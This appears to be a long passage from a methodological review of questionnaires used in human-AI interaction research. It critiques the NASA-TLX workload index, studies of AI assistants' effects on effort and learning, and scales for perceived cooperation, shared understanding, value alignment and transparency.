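NASA-TLX scores correlated at only 0.23 with the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, which asks how much a task used each of 17 mental and physical resources, such as short-term memory, hearing and hand movements. Two measures of workload should agree much more closely, but several of the 17 items, such as recognising faces or identifying shapes by touch, have nothing to do with typing. Someone could find the typing task exhausting and still get a low average across all 17 items.

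People notice differences in workload better when they try several versions of a task. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to write emails, buy things on a website or solve a mystery with a chatbot. Everyone did an ordinary version of their task, a more complex one and one with a clumsier presentation. Both harder versions scored higher for workload than the ordinary one in all three tasks. On the website, the average rose from 20 to 26 when the purchase was more complicated, and to 33 when the site instead hid item names until people moved the mouse over them and replaced sizes such as "Small" with numbers.

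### What does an average of six ratings mean?

Averaging ratings assumes that equal steps on the scale represent equal changes in workload. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence from Estes that ratings instead follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so moving from 40 to 50 may take a different increase in workload than moving from 80 to 90. They recommend statistical methods that use only the order of the ratings, or models that estimate the distances between them. *The mathematical meaninglessness of the NASA task load index* (Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey, 2023) makes a stronger criticism of the scale.

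An average also hides which ratings produced it. In this invented example, one person writes a report alone and another corrects a draft by an AI:

| Item | Writes the report alone | Corrects the AI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 75 | 45 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 10 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 35 |
| Performance (high means poor) | 25 | 70 |
| Effort | 75 | 30 |
| Frustration | 25 | 80 |
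| **Average** | **45** | **45** |

The first person worked hard under time pressure and was happy with the result. The second did much less work but ended up annoyed and dissatisfied. If a study reported only the averages, the AI would seem to have made no difference. The first person might benefit from more help, while the second needs a better assistant.

Reporting all six ratings solves this problem, but making six comparisons instead of one increases the chance of finding a difference by chance alone, especially if researchers choose which items to emphasise after seeing the results. In the sample of 75 CHI papers, 20 compared the items without calculating an overall score, and six used only some of the items. Two of those six used only mental demand, perhaps because the name is so similar to "mental workload".

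The form also varies. NASA's website has offered one version with lines from "low" to "high" and another from "very low" to "very high". Fourteen of the 75 papers described changes to the rating scale, and seven of those used a seven-point scale. Each step on such a scale is worth about 17 points of the original 100, so smaller changes may disappear when people round to the nearest number. Taylor found that the response format and rounding significantly affected how ratings were distributed, and that the format may also affect which differences between conditions are significant. In an older experiment by Noyes and Bruneau, people reported a higher workload for the same task when they filled in the form on a computer instead of on paper.

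### Weak agreement with other measures, and the case for asking anyway

If workload is a single thing, people's ratings of it should roughly agree with their performance and physiological signals. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, list ten correlations between NASA-TLX scores and performance on demanding tasks, from samples of 101 to 342 people. Higher scores clearly went with worse performance in only four.

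The separate ratings suggest one reason. In seven of the ten cases, people who rated their own performance as poor had done worse. But in the three tests that involved watching for rare signals over a long period, people who reported more effort did better. Ratings of poor performance and high effort both raise the NASA-TLX score even though they go with opposite results, so they partly cancel out as predictors when combined.

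Bodily signals don't give a definitive measure of workload. In a 2015 study that Matthews and colleagues cite, workload ratings and readings from five kinds of sensors were largely independent of one another. In other studies, harder tasks sometimes made people's heart rate more variable, even though researchers usually take higher variability as a sign of low workload.

The NASA-TLX also falls short of modern standards for building a scale. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database found that its development followed only five of 13 recommended steps. The 1986 document they reviewed contained no factor analysis or reliability estimate. Babaei and colleagues have since reported a reliability estimate (alpha) of 0.74, which is acceptable.

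*NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveys 550 studies and concludes that the scale is reasonably easy to use and reliably picks up differences that matter in experiments. Hart also sees the correlations among the scale's six ratings as a strength, because they suggest that all six reflect the same underlying thing.

Matthews and colleagues defend the scales on more practical grounds, which don't depend on knowing exactly what workload is. They argue that a scale is useful if it predicts something important, such as errors or whether an operator can take on another task. They also argue that workload and performance should not always agree. People can try harder to keep up their results, so a relaxed analyst and one close to exhaustion may make the same number of mistakes, and ratings are worth collecting because they can reveal that difference.

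This is a convincing reason to ask people how taxing a task was, but a weaker one to rely on a single overall score, given the mixed correlations with performance. The evidence for the NASA-TLX is strongest when the same people rate several versions of one task. Comparing a score of 38 from one study with a 45 from another is much riskier, since the difference could come from the weights, the layout or the people.

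### From producing to checking

An AI assistant changes what a task involves. A user who would have written an email now writes a prompt, waits, reads the draft and decides whether to send it, which may or may not be less work.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied this with small tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message. In their second study, 600 people predicted how long each task would take and how taxing it would be, both alone and with help. Some made predictions about help from an AI, and the others about help from another person. The table leaves out the predictions about a human helper. A sample of 1,001 people, 307 of whom also made predictions, did the tasks and were randomly assigned to work alone or with the 2024 model GPT-4o. Workload is the average NASA-TLX rating on a 7-point scale.

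| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted workload | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual workload | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People expected the AI to save nearly a minute, but the actual saving was small enough that it could be due to chance. On the easier half of the tasks, using the AI took ten seconds longer. Writing the prompt took an average of 49 seconds and dealing with the answer another 38.

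People who used the AI got about two-thirds of the reduction in effort they had predicted, and their workload ratings were about a quarter lower than those of people who worked alone. Yu and colleagues call the gap between expected and actual savings an illusion for both time and effort, but people's predictions about effort were mostly right. The AI made these tasks feel easier without making them much faster, which is a good reason to measure both time and effort.

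In the first study, where 498 people chose whether to use the AI, workload was instead slightly higher for AI users (2.11 compared with 1.99). But people may have turned to the AI when a task seemed hard, so this comparison is weak evidence that the AI added to their workload.

These tasks all took less than five minutes, and the researchers removed the few wrong or poor answers before comparing times and ratings. Checking probably matters much more when an AI writes a long report with one hidden mistake. A single rating at the end can't show whether prompting, waiting or checking was the taxing part. Researchers could ask for a quick rating after each stage, but the interruptions might add to the workload.

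The way an assistant behaves can also add to the user's workload. In the mystery task by Kuo and colleagues, the average workload score rose from 46 to 52 when the chatbot kept repeating the user's request, summarising what it had just shown and offering to continue. The score was 57 in the more complex version, where the chatbot inserted advertisements and kept changing the numbers people needed to open files.

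### Whose success is it?

The performance item asks how successful "you" were, so when an AI has written most of an email, the user could rate either the email or their own contribution.

Suppose a company improves its email assistant and users' performance ratings go from 60 to 15, where lower is better, while their other five ratings stay the same. The unweighted workload score falls by 7.5 points. The company could report that the new assistant reduces workload, even though users feel as much pressure, effort and frustration as before.

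Conversely, someone who only clicked "accept" on an excellent email written by the AI may feel they achieved nothing themselves and rate their performance as poor, which raises their workload score.

The effort item has a similar problem because people rate how hard they had to work to reach "your level of performance". One remedy is to keep the original items, report the performance rating separately, and add two questions that don't count toward the score, one about the quality of the result and one about the user's own contribution. If possible, researchers should also have someone else judge the result, because users may not notice an AI's mistakes.

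### When low effort is a bad sign

Assistants are usually meant to reduce effort, but low effort can also mean that the user has stopped thinking. Maier and colleagues studied this in August 2026 with 704 people who practised fraction arithmetic and then took a test without help. Four of the five groups practised with an assistant based on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The assistant gave hints by default and complete answers only on request.

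One of these groups had only the assistant. Another also received metacognitive feedback to help them reflect on their own thinking. After each problem, they saw how much of the work they had handed over and what this meant for their practice. A third group earned fewer points for correct answers when they had asked for more help, and a fourth had both the feedback and the points system. Everyone rated their effort on Paas's nine-point scale.

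| Group | Problems where people asked for the answer | Effort during practice (1–9) | Correct on the test | Effort during the test (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 7.63 | 65% | 7.57 |
| AI only | 18% | 7.55 | 62% | 7.77 |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 7.24 | 67% | 7.52 |
| AI with points for less help | 15% | 7.84 | 58% | 8.09 |
| AI with both | 10% | 7.51 | 64% | 7.70 |

The feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about half. Both effects were significant in the researchers' planned one-sided tests, but the estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals that just reach "no effect". The points system had no significant effect on either outcome.

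The feedback group reported the least effort, but they asked for fewer answers than the AI-only group and had the highest average on the test. A teacher who saw only the effort ratings might wrongly conclude that the feedback group had let the AI do the thinking. The group with the points system reported the most effort and had the lowest average. Perhaps the feedback helped people ask for the right kind of help, while the points system led them to struggle on without any.

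The ratings also hardly differed between people with and without an AI. One possible reason is that most people in the AI-only group never asked for a complete answer. The wording may also matter, because the question is how much effort the problems *required*. Someone who let the AI solve a hard problem could truthfully answer "a lot". Asking how much effort people *put in* would better show whether they had stopped thinking.

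Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of problems on which people asked the AI for the answer was associated with 32% lower odds of getting a test question right, even after adjusting for people's confidence. This doesn't prove that asking for answers hurt their learning, since people who were worse at fractions probably asked more often. But the pattern was visible in the chat logs and test results but not in the average effort ratings. To find out whether people are still thinking, researchers should record what people hand over to the AI and test what they can do without it.

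### Can an AI predict the ratings?

Kuo and colleagues also tried to predict workload before anyone has done the task. In their method, called Synthetic TLX, an AI model receives a task and fills in the NASA-TLX with the ratings it predicts a person would give. They tested four ways of instructing Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the same emails, websites and chatbot mysteries that the 162 people had worked on. The best way was to tell the model to imagine being a human and have it do the task first, for example by clicking through the website.

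With this method, the model's ratings correlated with people's at up to 0.83, but each correlation covers 54 averages that include all six items. Tasks at a computer nearly always involve more mental than physical demand. A model can achieve a fairly high correlation by reproducing this pattern, without using any information about a particular website.

The overall scores are a better test. The table shows them as unweighted averages out of 100, with the model's scores from the best method:

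| Task | People: ordinary | People: complex | People: clumsy | Model: ordinary | Model: complex | Model: clumsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 48 | 53 | 51 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Website | 20 | 26 | 33 | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| Chatbot mystery | 46 | 57 | 52 | 17 | 23 | 22 |

The model correctly predicted that both harder versions of every task would be more taxing than the ordinary one, but it greatly underestimated the workload of the email and mystery tasks. Kuo and colleagues reduced these gaps by adjusting the model's ratings to better match people's. However, they fitted and tested the adjustment on the same data, so it may work less well for new tasks.

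For both the emails and the website, the model also ranked the harder versions in the opposite order from people. The difference between people's scores was clear for the website, but for the emails it was small and could be due to chance. The model may have missed that shoppers had to move the mouse over each item to see its name, since its explanations didn't mention this. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 ranked the emails in the same order as Gemini. A minority of people agreed with the model, 16 of 54 for the emails and 11 of 54 for the website.

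Kuo and colleagues suggest using such predictions to improve a design before testing it with people, but warn against relying on them to compare two changes. A developer who used the model to choose between the two altered websites would have picked the one that people found more taxing.

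## How is perceived collaboration with an AI measured?

People rate the system on a trust scale and the task on the NASA-TLX. A collaboration scale can also cover what the person contributed and whether the person and the AI worked as a pair. Suppose two people both trust a writing assistant and find their work easy, but one spends an hour exchanging drafts with it while the other types in a title and keeps the first result. Only the first person collaborated with the AI in any ordinary sense, but both might give the same trust and workload ratings.

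As with trust, researchers often write their own questions to measure perceived collaboration. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), people who had worked on a puzzle with an AI rated teamwork statements such as "The AI and I had a shared goal". One of the teamwork items is about satisfaction, although someone can be satisfied with a tool's help without sharing a goal with it.

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) used theories of cooperation to develop two scales. On the Perceived Cooperativity Scale (PCS), people rate the AI as a partner. On the Teaming Perception Scale (TPS), they also rate themselves and the pair. The researchers wrote both scales in German, translated them into English, and tested them in three studies with 409 people in total.

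### Eight traits of a good partner

The PCS is based on joint activity theory, which describes what people need when they work together and depend on each other. According to the theory, good teams have common ground (shared knowledge and assumptions), can predict each other's actions, and can redirect each other when circumstances change. When two people carry a sofa downstairs, for example, both must know where it is going, the one below must anticipate the other's next step, and each must stop when the other says to.

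Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson used these ideas to describe eight traits of a good partner, human or machine. Attig and colleagues turned the traits into 15 items and kept 14. Every item starts with "I had the feeling that", and people answer from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). The table shortens the items slightly. Attig and colleagues say which items belong to observability, and the other matches follow from the items' order and wording.

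| Trait | Meaning | Items: the agent… |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Shows its state and intentions | could communicate its status; made clear what it wanted to achieve |
| Monitorability | Lets others follow progress and warns of trouble | kept me informed about its actions; could detect difficulties along the way |
| Communicativeness | Is informative, polite and aware of context | knew enough of my goals to collaborate; could adapt its communication to the situation |
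| Self-assessment | Knows its limits and balances initiative with guidance | could take or hand over the initiative; could react to external guidance |
| Reliability | Is predictable and dependable | was predictable in different situations; was dependable |
| Directability | Responds to direction from others | proceeded in a way I could influence; could use information I shared |
| Selectivity | Focuses on what matters most | could point out the most important information |
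| Coordination | Manages dependencies and keeps common ground | tried to solve problems that arose |

The dropped item was about whether the agent realised that the two partners had different approaches. It was only weakly related to the other items for two of the three partners in the first study. People also felt less sure about answering it than any other item, understandably, since they had to guess what their partner had noticed. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reused the item in a new scale, where it was again the weakest, with a loading of 0.47, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the other 12 items.

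No item in the final PCS directly covers knowing one's own limits, which is part of self-assessment. This matters for chatbots because one that confidently invents a reference could seem informative and dependable to a user who doesn't check, and so get a high score. All 14 items are also worded positively, so a user's habit of agreeing with statements raises the score.

### A card game with three partners

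In the first study, 94 students played Hanabi, a card game in which two players try to build sequences of cards in the right order. The players can't see their own cards, so they depend on hints from each other. Each student played two games with each of three partners:

- another person
- a program that follows rules based on how people play
- a program that learned by trial and error, with the rule-based program as its training partner

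Programs that learn with a single partner often play badly with anyone else, so Attig and colleagues expected the learned program to be the least predictable and the least cooperative. On the PCS, the human partner averaged 4.1, the rule-based program 3.7 and the learned program 2.4. The learned program scored more than one standard deviation below each of the others. The gap between the human and the rule-based program was small (Cohen's d = 0.23). Before they filled in the questionnaires, students found out who their partner had been, so this gap may partly reflect what they think of people and programs in general.

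The PCS can clearly detect a bad partner, but the learned program probably made moves that were hard to understand and also made more mistakes. A student who had just lost because of it might have rated it low on everything.

In the seven sets of ratings from the game and the chatbot study, PCS scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with how competent people found their partner, so the two scores share a little over half of their variation. The average correlation was 0.68 with the SIPA (a scale for perceived transparency), 0.57 with perceived warmth, and 0.53 with usefulness.

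Attig and colleagues expected a strong correlation with competence, because the ability to cooperate is a kind of competence. They also note that people answered all the questionnaires in one session, which can inflate correlations. Still, an assistant's PCS score could rise after an update simply because its answers have improved. Researchers who want to claim that an AI has become more cooperative should measure perceived competence too. A stricter test of the PCS would compare two Hanabi programs that win equally often, only one of which gives hints that people can follow.

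Attig and colleagues also made versions of both scales for human partners by replacing "the agent" with "the person". This lets researchers compare an AI with a human colleague, which isn't possible with most of the trust scales above. But the comparison is fair only if the items work the same way for both, and Attig and colleagues report no test of that.

### Rating yourself and the pair

The TPS draws on evolutionary theory, in which cooperating means giving something up so that someone else benefits. It also draws on philosophical accounts of shared action, in which partners commit to a common goal, support each other's part in it, and set aside personal aims that get in the way. On both views, people who contribute nothing are not really part of the team, so the TPS also has items about the user's own contribution.

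The table shows all nine items with the average ratings from the card game, again from 1 to 6.

| Subscale | Item | Human | Rule-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | The agent and I were a team | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Team | The agent and I worked together towards a goal | 4.9 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Team | The agent and I supported each other | 4.7 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Self | I contributed to achieving the common goal | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
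| Self | I put aside my own goals in favor of the agent | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Self | I supported the agent | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Partner | The agent contributed to achieving the common goal | 4.9 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Partner | The agent put aside its goals in favor of me | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Partner | The agent supported me | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| **All nine** | | **4.5** | **4.3** | **3.3** |

Students rated the team and their partner much lower when they played with the learned program, but they rated their own contribution about the same whoever they played with. These self-ratings may be accurate, because nobody can play Hanabi without cooperating. Attig and colleagues also suspect that people like to see themselves as good team players. With the learned program, students who found their partner less competent tended to rate their own contribution higher (a correlation of −0.36).

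The self subscale is also unreliable. Its alpha was between 0.37 and 0.50 in the card game and between 0.57 and 0.78 in the chatbot study. An alpha of 0.37 suggests that well over half of the differences between people's scores are random error, so a study could easily miss a real change in how much people contribute.

One cause is the item about putting aside one's own goals, which was almost unrelated to the rest of the TPS in the card game because both players wanted the same thing. With a chatbot, agreeing with this item can even be a bad sign. Someone who wanted a factual error corrected may get a simplified text instead and give up arguing. They have put aside their own goals in favour of the agent, and the TPS scores this as teamwork.

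A single average of all nine items hides these problems. The learned program got 3.3, close to the middle of the scale, even though students gave it only 2.4 as a partner and 2.8 for being a team, because their high ratings of themselves raised the average. Attig and colleagues recommend reporting the three subscales separately and using the overall score only if its alpha is at least 0.80. But the overall alpha was above 0.80 in all seven sets of ratings, including those for the learned program, so this rule does little to prevent misleading averages.

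The planned subscales also didn't match students' answers very well. In the card game, the items on the partner's contribution and support grouped with those on being a team, while the two items on putting goals aside formed a separate group. For the chatbots, the planned structure fitted better, so Attig and colleagues kept it.

### Four chatbots and a trip planner

In the second study, 182 people recruited online checked facts in encyclopedia articles with a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Everyone used four versions:

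- **Focused** helped to correct factual errors.
- **Augmented** did this and also added sources without being asked.
- **Conflicted** corrected errors but also simplified the text, which users didn't want.
- **Failed** gave no help with the facts and implied that it could correct spelling.

*Understanding successful human–AI teaming* (Attig, Winzer and colleagues, 2026) used these chatbots to study how an AI's autonomy and its fit with the user's goal affect the way people see it.

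In the third study, 133 electric car drivers used only the PCS to rate Tesla's trip planner, which recommends a route and charging stops. The table shows the alphas for both scales and how well a single factor fitted the 14 PCS items.

| What people rated | PCS: CFI | PCS: RMSEA | PCS: alpha | TPS team: alpha | TPS self: alpha | TPS partner: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human player | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
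| Rule-based program | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Learned program | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Focused chatbot | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Augmented chatbot | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Conflicted chatbot | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Failed chatbot | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Trip planner | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.91 | – | – | – |

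Attig and colleagues accepted a CFI of 0.90 or higher and an RMSEA of up to 0.10. By those standards, a one-factor model fits reasonably well in most cases. By Hu and Bentler's stricter cut-offs, the model's CFI is acceptable only for the failed chatbot, and its RMSEA is too high in every case.

The augmented chatbot is the clear exception, with a CFI of 0.80. Its alpha was still 0.90, so a researcher who checked only alpha would have seen no problem. Attig and colleagues conclude that the structure of the PCS may depend on the situation, but they don't explain why this chatbot stands out. Some people may have seen the unrequested sources as welcome initiative, while others may have felt they had less control. Items that usually rise and fall together would then be less strongly correlated.

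People can give an AI agent the same PCS score for different reasons, which matters because many newer agents do a lot without being asked. One person could find such an agent informative but hard to steer, and another could find it uninformative but easy to steer, yet their scores could be the same. Researchers who study these agents should check the factor structure in their own data and look at the items separately.

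Attig and colleagues suggest that designers use the item ratings to find out which of the eight traits an AI lacks. If users rate predictability low, for example, a team would know to improve it. This is a sensible way to get ideas, but their main result is that one factor explains most of the answers. If so, people are largely giving their overall judgment of the AI on each of the 14 items, and small differences between items may be noise.

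Attig and colleagues designed the PCS for a single task and the TPS mainly for partnerships that develop over repeated tasks. None of the three studies lasted long, so nobody has yet tested the TPS where it fits best, such as in an office where people have worked with the same assistant for months.

### Feeling understood

Someone can find an AI cooperative and still feel that it has misread the situation. In *On the Same Page*, Liang and Banks (2025) studied perceived shared understanding, a person's impression that they and the AI have the same knowledge and interpret it the same way. They asked 162 ChatGPT users to paste in part of a conversation that had gone well or badly and describe how their understanding had seemed similar to or different from the AI's.

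The answers fell into eight themes. Five came up in descriptions of both similar and different understanding: whether the AI grasped the user's words and intentions, whether it shared their goals and approach, whether the conversation flowed, whether it fitted the context, and whether the user was satisfied with the result. One person wrote, "I can use industry speak, and it understands what I mean". Another complained that the AI seemed to have forgotten that the story they were working on was a fantasy. The other three themes came up only in descriptions of different understanding: a lack of human-like abilities, technical limits, and doubts about the AI's answers.

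Liang and Banks, in *Perceived Shared Understanding Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, then developed a questionnaire from this work. Hegemann and colleagues adapted three of its items, on whether an AI "understands things as a human would", is aware of the meaning in the interaction, and understands the world around us. The adapted items cover how much the AI understands, but hardly address whether the understanding is shared. A user could believe that a chatbot understands the world very well but has completely misunderstood their question.

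Satisfaction and doubt also fit poorly as components of shared understanding, because a user can be satisfied with an answer from a chatbot that misread the question, or doubt an answer from one that understood it. If a questionnaire includes these themes, its scores will overlap with trust and perceived competence.

*TUX* (2026) uses a behavioural measure instead. In a study with 241 people, a person and an AI agent separately placed things under the same headers, without communication, feedback or an explicit common goal. The Tacit Understanding Index is the similarity between their placements. Using it alongside a questionnaire would help, because a friendly chatbot might make people feel understood even if it groups things quite differently from them.

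An AI can share an understanding with its user and still not do what the user wants. Hegemann and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that refuses a student's request for more time after a family emergency. The assistant has information about the user's past refusals of such requests, but the user would have agreed to this one. The researchers' 13-item scale measures perceived value alignment, with eight items on whether the AI understands the user's values and five on whether its actions reflect them. In a test with 259 people who had watched or read about a self-driving car or a travel assistant, a model with these two factors fitted the data well (CFI 0.969, RMSEA 0.058).

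All eight items on understanding are worded positively, such as "can put itself in my shoes", and all five on actions are worded negatively, such as "led me away from what I wanted". Hegemann and colleagues removed the only positive item on actions because it loaded too weakly. The two factors could therefore reflect two qualities or just the difference between positive and negative wording, as with the trust and distrust items of the TIAS.

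### Feeling trusted

People can also feel that an AI trusts them. A driver might feel trusted by a car that lets them take over at any time, but not by one that sounds an alarm whenever they look away. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Trust Me?*, developed the Perception of Being Trusted scale to measure this feeling. They used exploratory factor analysis in a study of people cooperating with vehicles, then confirmatory factor analysis in a study of cooperation with AI more generally. The two studies had 1,373 participants in total.

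Xie and colleagues also examined whether feeling trusted helps explain why people who readily trust machines trust a particular agent, and whether it relates to what they intend to do with an AI. They conclude that the scale is valid and predicts these intentions. But someone who trusts a car may assume that the car trusts them too, so feeling trusted could be a cause or a result of trusting the car. An experiment could distinguish the two by giving people cars that drive equally well but differ in how often they interfere with the driver.

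### Counting what people do

The Collaboration Intensity Scale, from *Understanding and Enhancing Human-Voice Assistant Collaboration* (Zabel, Blaurock and colleagues, 2025), measures what people do with an assistant, whereas the scales so far measure how an interaction felt. Its 30 items cover how people use voice assistants such as Siri, from setting a timer to letting the assistant pay for things. Zabel and colleagues define collaboration intensity as how effectively and productively a person engages with the assistant in pursuit of a joint task.

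Ratings are turned into yes or no, with the top three of the five response options counting as yes. The scale then uses the Rasch model, in which the chance that someone does something depends on how intensively they collaborate and how difficult the behaviour is:

**chance = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − intensity))**

Difficulty covers anything that discourages people, including effort, distrust and awkward design. The table lists the difficulties from the second of two surveys, with the chances for an average user, who has an intensity of 0, and for someone with an intensity of 2.

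| Behaviour | Difficulty | Average user | Intensive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the assistant pay | 4.01 | 2% | 12% |
| Asking for restaurants nearby | 1.39 | 20% | 65% |
| Giving it access to all personal data | 1.14 | 24% | 70% |
| Using it for navigation | 0.14 | 47% | 87% |
| Asking it to learn something new | −0.75 | 68% | 94% |

This method scores a wide range of demanding uses higher than one simple use repeated every day. Researchers can also add items as assistants gain new abilities.

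The surveys took place in Germany in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The first had 319 participants, mostly young and well educated, and the second had 321 who were broadly representative of internet users in Germany. The scale's reliability was 0.79 in the first survey and 0.88 in the second. A 12-item short form had a reliability of 0.77. Scores correlated at 0.32 with openness to new technology and at −0.19 with a commitment to keeping control of one's personal data. People with higher scores also used voice assistants more often, even after Zabel and colleagues adjusted for gender and openness to technology.

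That last result is unsurprising, since a scale that counts uses should be related to how often people use the assistant. The data are also all self-reported, and Zabel and colleagues recommend comparing the scores with usage logs.

The bigger problem is that the scale measures how much people involve a voice assistant in their lives, not whether the collaboration is effective or productive. That is useful to know, but a higher score isn't necessarily better. Someone who accepts every suggestion and shares all their data scores higher than someone who shares only what a task needs and rejects bad advice. Some of the scale's labels are also confusing. "Transparency" here means that users reveal information to the system, while in most AI research it means that the system reveals information to users.

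Other scales cover a single kind of work. The Human-AI Collaboration Dynamics scales are for people who use generative AI in academic research. Their developers tested them with 1,135 staff and students at 16 universities in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, and produced four versions with two to five factors. Because the versions differ, two studies that report scores for "collaboration dynamics" may not have measured the same things. A separate five-item scale measures how far generative AI augments people's research.

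### Is there a partner to rate?

Many of these items make sense only if the AI is some kind of partner. To agree that "The agent put aside its goals in favor of me", a person has to believe that it had goals. Someone who sees a chatbot as an excellent tool has no good way to say so on the TPS. If they disagree that they and the chatbot were a team, they get the same low score as someone who saw it as a teammate and found it useless.

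Attig and colleagues' own data suggest that this difficulty is real. They asked the card players how confident they felt about each answer, and on the TPS the players were least confident about the item on the partner putting aside its goals. They also found this item hard to answer about a human partner, though, because both players had the same goal.

They answer the objection by arguing that the scales measure how an AI seems to its user, and that people respond socially even to quite simple machines. Liang and Banks likewise set aside whether an AI really understands anything and study whether it appears to. Attig and colleagues add that people can feel part of a team with an AI only if they see it, at least to some degree, as something that pursues goals and makes decisions. They therefore recommend the TPS only for systems that seem to act in this way, in tasks that need real contributions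 from both sides. The trip planner calculates a good route but doesn't noticeably act on its own, so they didn't use the TPS for it. They used the PCS there to see whether it still worked for something close to a tool.

The card game gives this reply some support. Students knew that the rule-based program was a program when they rated it, but still gave it 4.4 for being a team, compared with 4.7 for the human player. So people will call even a fairly simple program a teammate without mistaking it for a person. But "we were a team" might also mean that the game went well.

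Leaving the TPS out of the trip planner study spared drivers some odd questions, but it also missed a chance to test whether the scale distinguishes partners from tools. Low teamwork scores from drivers who found the planner useful would have been good evidence that it does. High scores would have suggested that the TPS mostly measures satisfaction.

The same doubt applies to the PCS results for the trip planner. An alpha of 0.91 shows that drivers answered consistently, but they could have done so by treating every item as a question about how good the planner was. Attig and colleagues asked for confidence ratings only in the card game, so they can't tell whether drivers found it strange to rate how a route planner "tried to solve problems that arose during our cooperation".

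Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by asking people directly what they think the AI is. Müller, Graf and colleagues (2025), in *Is it me or is it us*, did so in an experiment where 94 people worked with agents that had no, partial or high autonomy. They measured several signs of teamwork, including whether people saw the agent as a team member or a tool, how much the person and the agent depended on each other, and whether people identified with the team. A study that asked whether people saw the AI as a partner or a tool, and added a "does not apply" option to each TPS item, could report scores separately for the two groups, which would make a low score much easier to interpret.

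## How is perceived transparency measured?

People use "transparency" loosely to mean what a system discloses, what users feel they understand, or what users can in fact predict or explain. For example, a bank's AI might turn down a loan and disclose "income too low" as the reason. The applicant may then feel that they understand the decision, but still be unable to say whether earning €5,000 more a year would change it.

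Questionnaires measure only how well people feel they understand a system. On the SIPA scale, people rate how clear the system seems, and on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and the System Causability Scale, they rate its explanations.

### Awareness of what a system is doing

SIPA is based on Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness. People have situation awareness when they perceive what matters around them, understand it, and can predict what will happen next. For example, a driver sees brake lights, realises that traffic is slowing, and expects to stop. Automation can weaken this awareness because people no longer handle the information themselves.

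Schrills (2025), in *Integrating Humans and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Tasks*, applies the same three levels to an AI's handling of information:

| Facet | Item |
|---|---|
| Transparency | It was transparent to me which information was collected by the system |
| Transparency | The information that the system could acquire was observable for me |
| Understandability | It was understandable to me how the collected information led to the result |
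| Understandability | The system's information processing was comprehensible to me |
| Predictability | With the information accessible for me, the result was foreseeable for me |
| Predictability | The system's information processing was predictable for me |

People answer from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree), and the score is the average of their answers. Researchers can also average each pair of items separately. The loan applicant might agree with the first item because they know the bank looked at their income, but disagree with the fifth.

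The scale started with 12 items. Its developers removed the reverse-worded ones, partly because of comments from users, so all the remaining items are worded positively, as in the PCS. Attig and colleagues found that SIPA scores rise with PCS scores. They describe a nine-item version of SIPA, but the paper they cite for it, by Schrills and Franke (2023), has only the six items above. Readers should check which items a study used before comparing its scores with others.

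*Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness* (Schrills, Sieger and colleagues, 2024) tested SIPA with 317 users of Germany's COVID-19 contact-tracing app and 230 Spotify users who had created a radio station from a song. SIPA's alpha was 0.93 among the app users and 0.91 among the Spotify users. Among the Spotify users, SIPA scores correlated at 0.62 with an existing questionnaire for recommendation systems and at 0.30 with trust. The paper reports no factor analysis, so it adds no evidence that the six items form three facets.

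The Spotify users also answered a plain-language version, with items such as "I understand what the system does with the information". The two versions correlated at only 0.52, which is low for questionnaires meant to measure the same thing. One possible reason is that every plain-language item starts with "I", so some people may have been rating their own skill with technology as well as the system's clarity. People who enjoy technology did score higher on the plain-language version (a correlation of 0.33), while scores on the original had no clear relationship with enjoying technology. The paper also prints the plain-language items where the original English ones should be, so researchers who copy the scale from it, rather than from the dissertation, will use the wrong version.

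Neither group compared a more transparent system with a less transparent one. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) did, using a robot with two versions of its eyes, one meant to reveal more about what the robot was processing. The 33 participants gave that version an average SIPA score of 4.9, compared with 3.42 for the plain eyes. This is good evidence that SIPA scores depend on what a system shows, but we can't tell from the ratings alone whether people understood the robot any better.

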